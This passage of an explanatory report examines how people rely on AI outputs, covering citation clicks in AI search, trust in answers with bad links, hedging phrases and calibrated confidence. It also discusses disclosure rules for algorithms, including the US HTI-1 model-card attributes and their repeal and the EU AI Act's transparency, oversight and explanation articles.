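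The path helps little if the maze is easy. If she could solve it in ten seconds, she would net 95 cents on her own and have no use for the AI. She would also check without the path if the reward were larger. At two dollars per correct answer, solving the maze herself would net 170 cents, against 160 for accepting the AI's answer. In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people relied on wrong answers.

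Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They think most tasks don't allow this, whatever the explanation. A maze is an exception, because a valid path proves that the exit is right, whereas no short text can prove that a project will succeed.

Their argument fits much of what happened at MIT Solve. If an AI rejects an entry for lacking a budget, a screener can look for the budget, but she would have to know the field to check whether an entry lacks novelty. The written reasons swayed screeners only on the subjective criteria, where checking was hard. On the objective criteria, the researchers tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who engaged more with the AI's advice to reject were more likely to override it, particularly when they had the reasons. This is weak evidence,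 since screeners who already doubted the advice may have clicked more, and the clicks don't show whether the overrides were correct.

At Tapestry, an allocator could check the rule's arithmetic in seconds, but this would only confirm that the average was 15. She had to wait a week to find out whether the shop would sell 15 bags. An explanation that pointed to something she could look up, such as whether sales had also jumped at nearby shops, would have let her test the story about the rain.

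An output can also be easy to check without an explanation. The lung tool at Urbanside gave no reasons for its marks, but radiologists could check each one quickly. A link in a chatbot's answer could save work in the same way if the linked page contains the evidence and the user opens it.

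## Sources and expressed uncertainty in AI search and chatbots

AI search engines look up web pages and use them to write an answer, usually with links to some of the pages. Google places such answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can also cite web pages. In principle, a reader can check an answer by opening a link. Chatbots can also express doubt in words, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but". The general public sees these links and hedges without receiving training materials like those written for the pathologists.

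### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* is based on the browsing of 900 American adults who let an app record it in March 2025. That month, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Of these summaries, 88% cited three or more sources, but people clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of their visits to results pages with a summary.

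The true figure may be a little different. The researchers didn't see the pages as users saw them, but repeated each search in April, when Google may have written a different summary. They also looked for clicks only on the first three links. If a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they credited the click to the summary, which could make the figure too high. Overall, the researchers probably didn't miss many clicks.

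People also clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to those without one. This gap doesn't measure the summaries' effect, because Google writes them much more often for some kinds of search than for others. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries in seven countries and received an AI answer to 49% of the questions but only 4% of the searches for a particular website. People who search for a website by name nearly always want to click on it, so pages without a summary would get more clicks even if summaries had no effect.

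Ignoring the links can be reasonable when a wrong answer would do little harm and the person would soon notice it, as with how long to boil an egg. A wrong answer matters more to someone deciding whether to get a vaccine, but the published averages don't separate the two kinds of question.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students welcomed the citations and compared Copilot favourably with chatbots that had given them none. In most cases, though, seeing a citation convinced them that they didn't need to look further. One said of the cited website, "I don't want to spend more time on it".

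The students also said they would check an answer that had real consequences before acting on it. The study can't show whether they would, since nothing depended on their answers. Seymour and colleagues suggest that students may be especially trusting because citations in academic papers are usually accurate. The study used a version of Copilot based on GPT-4, but a newer model would not necessarily make people more willing to click.

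### Present, relevant and supporting

One student asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The answer cited a page from an NHS trust, which the student took as a sign of quality. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the student discovered that it advertised "Sage and Thyme", a course on how to talk to people in distress.

The student had found the answer plausible, including the claim that thyme might cause excessive bleeding or bruising. The table shows how useful three different links beside that claim would be. Only the first link comes from the study.

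| Where the link leads | Is a source present? | Is it relevant? | Does it support the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A training course named after sage and thyme | Yes | No | No |
| A page about cooking with thyme that does not mention bleeding | Yes | Yes | No |
| A medical page reporting that thyme can cause excessive bleeding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Readers can see at a glance whether an AI's answer cites a source, but they usually have to open the page to tell if it is relevant and read it to tell if it supports the claim. A page that supports the claim may still be wrong, so a good citation shows only that the AI reported its source correctly.

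Opening the page made the student wonder whether the answer was true, but this happened only because the interviewer had asked about it.

Several students said they would check an answer by searching for it on Google. Many also believed that Copilot worked by running a web search and summarising the results. This is roughly right, because Copilot draws on results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A Google search may therefore lead to the same pages, in which case it is not an independent check. It can still catch mistakes the AI itself made, such as confusing a herb with a training course.

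### Trust in answers with bad links

To measure how links affect trust, Li and Aral ran an experiment in March and April 2024 with 4,927 Americans. Everyone read the same answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Google's AI search had generated the answers that January, and the researchers varied what appeared with them. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

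Adding links raised the trust score by 0.091 points, a small effect equal to about 1.5% of the scale's range. Links also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend.

For seven of the queries, the researchers made a second version of the answer with one link replaced by a bad one. Five of the bad links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Each person in the group with links saw three of these altered answers. They trusted them only 0.021 points less than answers with valid links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

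Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they changed only one link per answer and left any others intact. Their margin of error also allows for a drop in trust of almost 0.05 points, which would cancel about half the benefit of having links.

The participants had little reason to check the links, because they received $2.40 whatever they did and no decision depended on the answers. They spent about six seconds longer on pages with links and made about one extra click for every three pages, so most of them probably never discovered that a link was bad. The experiment is good evidence that people don't notice bad links under these conditions, but it doesn't show that they would still trust an answer after finding one.

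Two of Google's original answers had faulty citations, which the researchers left unchanged. The answer about how governments fight inflation included ways to fight deflation, such as raising spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Even so, inflation was one of only three subjects on which links significantly increased trust. The answer about vaccines recommended a booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommended one for a much wider range of ages.

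Other additions to the page had larger effects than links. Some participants saw a line giving the percentage of users who had found Google's answers on the subject helpful. Li and Aral chose these percentages at random, but low ones reduced trust by 0.213 points compared with high ones. A general explanation of how AI search works and of its advantages and limitations had no effect on average.

### Votes for answers with more citations

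People also favour links when they choose between answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users put their own questions to two unnamed AI search models and vote for the better answer. The website collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

The researchers used the same kind of formula as in the Danish choice survey to find out which features were associated with winning. A positive coefficient for a feature means that answers with more of it tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for answer length.

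For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model split the answers into separate claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. For either type, an answer that leads by one unit on the researchers' scale has about a 57% chance of winning if the two answers are otherwise equal. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

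Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A model that searches more widely may write a better answer and also cite more pages, some of them irrelevant. Users may have voted for the better answer. One model won 63.9% of the time when it could take in a large amount of search material and 57.6% when it could take in less. Some of the irrelevant citations were near misses, in which the claim differed so subtly from the page that users would have had to read closely to notice.

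Users slightly preferred answers that cited technical forums or social media, and were slightly less likely to prefer those that cited Wikipedia. The researchers think Wikipedia may have done worse because its articles are often long and broad, or not recent enough for the question. In one example about sports news, the winning answer cited the sports pages of a news outlet and the losing one cited Wikipedia. Users may have been responding to the source itself or only to the more recent information.

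Developers often train language models on human preferences. If users reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, training on their votes would do little to teach a model to find pages that support its claims. Developers could correct for this by separately testing whether the citations support the claims.

### When links improve people's answers

Links were more helpful in an experiment where people had to choose an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The participants looked for sources to verify ChatGPT's answers and took contradictions in them as a sign that it was unreliable.

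The researchers then asked 308 people to answer difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Theta was sometimes wrong, and its answers came with or without links and with or without supporting details. These details are arguments for the answer, like the AI's written reasons at MIT Solve, though Kim and colleagues call them explanations.

| What came with Theta's answer | Effect when Theta was right | Effect when Theta was wrong |
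| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting details | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Links | People relied on it more, though less so than with details | People relied on it less |

Supporting details made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong, while links made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This result for links seems to conflict with the finding that a bad link made no difference to trust, but the tasks were very different. Theta's users had to give their own answers to questions that a web page can settle, such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal. The people reading Google's answers only had to rate them, and no single page can settle a question like whether gun control reduces crime.

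Links had a drawback too. People who saw links, supporting details or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Participants in an earlier study of AI search, which the researchers cite, rarely clicked on the links, so some of this confidence may come from links that people didn't open.

People relied less on a wrong answer when its supporting details contradicted each other than when the details were consistent or absent. The evidence comes from only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Contradictions may become a less useful warning as models improve, because a model can be consistent and still wrong.

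Seymour and colleagues doubt that citations can ever solve wrong answers, since an AI that makes mistakes in its answer can make the same kind of mistake in its citations. This is a good reason not to trust an answer just because it has a citation, but it is less convincing as an argument against providing citations, because a reader can open one and find out that it is wrong. They also suggest adding a button that runs the user's question through an ordinary search engine, or showing search results beside the AI's answer. Either would make checking easier for people who won't open a new page, though they would still need to recognise a good source.

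### What a model's answer reveals about its confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words as it writes, but users normally see only the text. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gave to each option. For a question with a short written answer, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability it gives to "true".

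*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader. Across several experiments, 301 people read answers from three models, all now outdated, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The table gives the AUC, the measure most developers reported for the tools at Urbanside. Here the AUC is the chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

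| Model and type of question | The model's own probability | Readers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

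That overconfidence may be partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. To get a range of difficulty, they included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. People used to a chatbot that is usually right had no obvious way to know that accuracy was this low. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

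Longer answers made the problem worse. In a second set of experiments, the researchers compared full explanations, short ones and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's full explanations were typically 115 words long and its short ones 34. Readers were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling which were right. On the scale used in the table, they scored 0.54 at this for the longest answers and 0.57 for the bare statements. This is a reason to be cautious about the votes on Search Arena, where longer answers also did better.

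In the second set of experiments, the researchers also instructed each model to write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its actual confidence. Readers were more confident when the model sounded more sure. However, models told to sound unsure sometimes added reasons for doubt, so the stated confidence wasn't the only difference between the answers.

To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's probability, Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording already matched. In those cases, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

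Yet knowing when to doubt the model didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, just as it didn't help the weaker user in the first section. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. When a chatbot says "I am not sure", users may need a search engine or an expert to benefit from the warning.

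### Matching the words to the record

A hedge is informative if it is tied to calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often the model is right. Developers could do this in four steps:

1. Obtain a confidence score for each answer, for example from the model's probabilities.
2. Test the model on questions with known answers to find out how often it is right at each level of confidence.
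3. Assign a phrase to each range, such as "I'm not sure" for answers that are right less than half the time.
4. Test whether readers understand the phrases as intended.

The last step is necessary because small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how many people relied on an answer when it began with different phrases:

| Start of the answer | People who relied on it |
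| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be due to chance. The difference between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is probably real, although a developer might well have treated the two as equivalent. British intelligence analysts avoid some of this confusion by using terms with published probability ranges.

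Whether a chatbot expresses uncertainty in the first person may also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested different expressions of uncertainty on 404 people. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but finding a significant effect for only one wording doesn't prove that the two wordings differ in their effects.

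Microsoft now cites this experiment in its design guidance for AI products. It suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" and "I am 60% confident that", and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, so developers should test them with users. A phrase like "I am 60% confident" should also match the system's record of correct answers. If the system is right 90% of the time when it uses the phrase, readers will reject many good answers.

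### A hedge on every answer

Developers might hedge every answer because doing so is simple and makes the system look modest. To illustrate the drawback with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 210 are wrong.

| Chatbot's confidence | Answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 600 | 30 |
| Medium | 250 | 75 |
| Low | 150 | 105 |

A reader has time to check 150 of the 1,000 answers. If "I'm not sure" appears only on the low-confidence ones, she can check exactly those and find 105 errors. If it appears on all of them, she has to choose at random and can expect to find only about 32, the same as if there were no hedges.

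A user can learn something from a hedge only if hedges are more common on wrong answers than on right ones. When hedges appear only on low-confidence answers, they mark half of the wrong answers (105 of 210) but less than 6% of the right ones (45 of 790). A hedged answer is then wrong 70% of the time, compared with 21% for answers in general. When every answer has a hedge, a hedged answer is also wrong 21% of the time, so the user learns nothing from the hedge about any of them.

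A hedge on every answer can still affect what people do. If it makes a reader reject a random tenth of 1,000 answers, she avoids 21 wrong ones but loses 79 right ones. She may also stop noticing the hedge, just as breast radiologists at Urbanside learned to dismiss a tool that marked too many harmless spots.

### Doubt about a single claim

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. The typical Google summary in Pew Research Center's data was 67 words, long enough to contain several claims that might not be equally reliable.

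Li and Aral tested a way of marking individual statements. Some participants saw green highlighting where Google had supposedly found similar content on the web, and orange where it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers added the colours by hand. They call this uncertainty highlighting, but the colours stood for corroboration by other web pages, not the model's confidence.

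Highlighting reduced trust by 0.157 points on average, and answers with only orange highlighting were trusted 0.338 points less than answers with both colours. If the two versions appeared about equally often, these figures suggest that trust in answers with both colours hardly changed and that nearly all of the loss came from answers with orange alone. Li and Aral, however, report that trust fell with both versions. Nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting, so the effect of positive information alone is unknown.

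Lower trust may be reasonable here, because the researchers used orange for claims that conflicted with other evidence online. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether they doubted only the orange statements or the rest of the answer too.

The highlighting didn't lead people to investigate, either. People who saw it spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw the plain answer. This may be because the researchers had removed the links from the highlighted answers, so anyone who doubted an orange statement had no source to open. A search engine could link each orange statement to the page that contradicts it, so readers would know which claim to check and where to start.

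## Rules that list what must be disclosed about an algorithm

Chatbot developers mostly decide for themselves whether to add links or express doubt. In some other fields, lawmakers have listed what developers must tell people about an algorithm. In 2025, the United States introduced such a list for predictive tools in health record software, then adopted a rule in October 2026 that repeals it. The European Union also has requirements for AI in areas such as lending and hiring, but most will not apply until December 2027 or later.

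### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

American hospitals and doctors need federally certified health record software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so nearly all hospitals have it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the certification criteria. In December 2023 it finalised a rule, HTI-1, which HHS (2023) described as the first of its kind. The rule was meant to give clinical users a consistent, baseline set of information about the algorithms in their software.

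The rule covered tools that predict something about a patient, such as the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or of returning to hospital soon after discharge. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the repeal, starting in January 2025 certified software that offered such a tool had to provide 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, adds that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on screen through a menu or link. People in the field often call such a summary a model card.

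The attributes fall into nine groups. The last column shows what the card for an invented sepsis tool might contain.

| Group | Attributes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and output | 4 | Developer's name; developer paid for the work; a score from 0 to 100; a prediction |
| Purpose | 4 | Helps doctors and nurses spot sepsis in adults in intensive care; they make the decision |
| Warnings | 2 | Not for children; many false alarms after major surgery |
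| Training data and inputs | 4 | 60,000 intensive care stays at two city hospitals; uses age but not race |
| Fairness during development | 2 | Developer compared error rates for men and women |
| External validation | 4 | Not available |
| Performance | 5 | Alerts for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, at the same two hospitals |
| Monitoring | 4 | Yearly check by the developer; no results from this hospital |
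| Updates | 2 | Every two years |

### What a doctor could learn about a sepsis alert

Suppose a doctor works on an ordinary ward, where 2% of patients have sepsis, and the tool's developer tested it in intensive care, where 20% did. If the tool's error rates stay the same, 1,000 patients in each place would give these results:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
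| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | 67% | 14% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 90% |

The tool is slightly more accurate on the ward, but about six out of seven alerts there are false alarms. The true figure could be worse, because a tool trained in intensive care may make more errors elsewhere.

The card doesn't include the 14%. To calculate it, the doctor would have to notice where the developer tested the tool and know how common sepsis is on her ward. She is unlikely to work this out at a patient's bedside. A data specialist could do it once for the whole hospital and advise ward staff to check for other signs of sepsis before acting on an alert.

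The doctor also can't learn from the card why the tool flagged this patient, because all 31 attributes describe the tool as a whole rather than any single output. Pathologists wanted this kind of general information about a diagnostic assistant before using it. But the list omits how the developer produced the ground truth, which mattered to them and to the managers at Urbanside. Doctors have used several definitions of sepsis, and no attribute specifically covers which one the developer applied to the training data. A tool that finds 80% of cases under one definition may find far fewer under another.

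Developers could also mark some attributes as unavailable, including external validation and performance on the hospital's own patients. These are among the most useful entries for judging whether a tool will work at a particular hospital. If they are marked unavailable, a buyer at least knows that she needs to run her own test.

### ONC's reasons for removing the list

In December 2025, about a year after the requirement began, ONC proposed to delete all the source attributes. The proposal, HTI-5 (Federal Register, 2025), would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one that contained the attributes.

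Part of the reasoning was political. ONC had cited President Biden's executive order on safe AI when it adopted HTI-1. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and issued a new one directing agencies to review measures taken under Biden's and undo any that conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden's order.

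ONC also argued that people were not using the information. Developers had told it that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes. It had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified one, or that the requirement had improved care, for example by leading a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own data.

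When ONC adopted HTI-1, it expected hospitals with more information to choose more accurate tools, and it estimated that better sepsis detection alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later understood that these benefits were not appearing. Developers also complained that the requirement covered certified record software but not similar AI sold by many other companies. ONC replied that it lacked the legal authority to treat them all alike.

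The evidence that nobody read the attributes is weak. ONC cited no survey of clinicians and no count of how often they opened a card. The claim about clinicians' time came from an April 2025 letter by the EHR Association, which represents the developers who had to supply the information. The association sent the letter less than four months after the requirement took effect.

Developers can also count how often people use a feature. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC cites figures from Epic, a large supplier of record software, whose customers had reconciled 66 million medications with records from other providers. Similar figures on use of the attributes would have been much better evidence than a lack of published reports.

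A year is also a short time for savings to appear. The managers at Urbanside spent most of 2019 evaluating five tools, and a hospital that finds a weakness in its sepsis alert may have to wait for a contract to end before replacing it.

Still, it is plausible that few clinicians opened the cards, because people in experiments often ignored explanations of a single output that they could easily have read. ONC seems to have expected that clinicians would need encouragement. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), its handout about the requirement, advised them to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

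### The objections and the final rule

TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision-support criterion, which included the attributes, unchanged. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the model cards to nutrition labels. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) objected that the government was about to weaken oversight of clinical AI when it should have strengthened it.

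Hospitals and clinicians also argued that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). This suggests that some of them valued the information, or at least wanted someone else to be responsible for producing it. Like the pathologists' requests, however, the objection shows what people said they wanted and doesn't show that anyone had used the cards.

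ONC scaled back many other parts of the proposal, removing 14 criteria instead of 34 and keeping those on privacy and security. But it removed every source attribute, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* gives the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its effective date as 28 December 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that HHS expects the rule as a whole to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs, so only part of that sum comes from dropping the attributes.

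Developers can still supply the information voluntarily, and hospitals can ask for it in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their agreements for this reason. A small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power to insist, even if a large one has it. Some predictive tools must also meet Food and Drug Administration requirements, and anti-discrimination laws still apply.

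ONC argued that developers would keep several other features it deregulated because those features were so widely used. It said it removed the model cards because hardly anyone used them, so that argument doesn't apply to the cards. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, possibly HTI-6.

Researchers will also have less information about how people use certified software, because the final rule limits reports on how the software performs in real use to the interfaces that let programs exchange data. ONC took Epic's medication figures from earlier reports of this kind.

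### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some AI systems and sets the strictest requirements for those it allows but classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. AI in some products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

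Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to the deployer. They have to cover:

- the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and how the provider measured it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or put people's health, safety or rights at risk
- its performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
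- its input data, or relevant information about the data used to train and test it, where appropriate
- any features that help explain an output, and information that helps the deployer interpret outputs and use them properly
- the arrangements for human oversight, planned changes and maintenance

Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants. The instructions might include its overall accuracy and state that it is less accurate for recent immigrants, and that a score of 70 only ranks an applicant against others and does not mean a 70% chance of repayment. The bank can then send recent immigrants' applications to an experienced loan officer, if she judges them better than the system does.

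Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it while it is in use can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its outputs correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. At the bank, an officer would need enough information to question a score and a way to set it aside.

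These requirements describe what the overseer should be able to do, but they can't guarantee that she does it. An officer with hundreds of applications to review may simply accept most scores. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this helps only if they also have enough time.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This requirement is closer to corroboration than anything in the American list, but it could still fail if both people compare the same blurred photograph, because they may make the same mistake.

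### What the rejected applicant can ask

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights.

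A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank relied heavily on an algorithm's score, and that the main elements were a missed payment and her short time in her current job. If the missed payment was someone else's, she would know what to dispute. She wouldn't necessarily learn how the algorithm calculates a score or how often it is wrong.

The article doesn't give her a right to have the decision reversed. Some people who questioned a researcher about the Austrian employment algorithm wanted more than the article offers, since they asked about appeals and ways to correct the result. But an explanation makes an appeal easier if another law or the bank's own procedures allow one.

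The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers a list of uses that includes hiring, credit and public benefits, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor used diagnostic software would therefore usually have no such right. The British jurors made a similar distinction, but the Danish survey suggests that many patients would want an explanation.

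Providers and deployers originally had to meet the main high-risk duties from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The legal news article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86, which is in a separate chapter of the Act but depends on the definition of a high-risk system.

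### Who receives the information, and when

| | Who receives it | When | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTI-1 | Users of certified health record software | Whenever they look it up | The system |
| Article 13 | The organisation using the system | With the system | The system, with help in reading its outputs |
| Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | During use | The system and single outputs |
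| Article 86 | The person affected | After a decision, on request | The single decision |

A loan officer and a rejected applicant need different information. The officer can still change the decision, so it helps her to know that the system does badly on recent arrivals. The applicant asks after the bank has decided, so learning that a missed payment led to the rejection is more useful to her than an error rate. HTI-1 gave patients no information directly, and the attributes it listed would not have helped them challenge a particular prediction.

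The American list was more specific. It had separate entries for performance at the developer's own sites and elsewhere, and for fairness in each, so a hospital could compare two tools line by line. Article 13 leaves more to the provider's judgement, with phrases such as "where appropriate", which lets a provider omit irrelevant details but also makes it easier to omit inconvenient ones. A fixed list doesn't guarantee useful answers either. The engineer who described a medical model's inputs as "images and metadata" completed the entry but gave doctors no information they could use.

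Neither regime guarantees that the buyer will learn how people labelled the training data. The EU requires providers to describe their labelling procedures, where relevant, in the technical documentation they keep for regulators. A manager like those at Urbanside might therefore have to ask the provider for information that a regulator could demand.

### Whether disclosure is wasted if users don't read it

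ONC's case against the attributes rests on a more general argument about disclosure. Developers have to write and check the entries and update them whenever a tool changes, and hospitals may pay for this work through higher prices. Entries that clinicians never read can't change what they do. A complete card may even do harm if a hospital takes it as a sign of approval. HTI-1 required developers to report how well a tool performed but set no minimum, so a very poor tool could have had a complete card.

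The usual reply is that a few people can read the information for everyone else. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, by AHIMA, an association for people who manage health information, notes that organisations would also use the attributes to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Similarly, British intelligence officials could have their analysts read a technical annex for them.

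Suppose 500 doctors and nurses use the invented sepsis tool and the card takes ten minutes to read. If all of them read it, that takes about 83 hours of staff time. If one data specialist spends three hours on it instead, she can work out that only 14% of alerts on the ward are correct and tell the staff what to do about it. A usage log would then record only one of the 501 people opening the card, even though all of them had benefited from it.

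A disclosure can therefore be useful even if few clinicians use it, but only if there is a specialist to read it. ONC's claim covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses, and if none of them had opened a card, the hospital's staff would have gained nothing from it. The lack of published evidence doesn't show whether hospitals use the cards, because a hospital that looks up a tool's training data before switching it on has little reason to publish that it did.

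The managers at Urbanside are better evidence that buyers will do this work, because they looked into developers' labels and tests. But they did so in 2019, years before HTI-1, which also suggests that determined buyers can get such information without a rule like it. A legal duty probably matters most to hospitals that can't negotiate or don't know what to ask, but they are also the least likely to employ someone who can interpret the answers.

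Researchers and auditors could help such hospitals by comparing tools and publishing the results, but only if they can see the information. HTI-1 made the attributes available inside the hospital's own software, which outside researchers don't normally have access to. The EU Act requires providers of many high-risk systems to register them in a database and include the instructions for use. The public will be able to read most entries, but not those for policing, migration and border control. A consumer group could then compare credit-scoring systems for people who don't read the instructions themselves.

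Disclosure rules can also influence developers before anyone reads the disclosures. A developer who has to write "not available" under external validation may decide to run the test, particularly if a competitor already has. Nobody seems to have measured how often HTI-1 had this effect, and it can't be measured by counting how many users opened the cards.

The argument about wasted cost is weakest against Article 86, because the organisation has to explain a decision only when someone asks. Few people may ask, since they first have to know that a high-risk system was involved. Another article of the Act therefore requires deployers to tell people when a listed system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.
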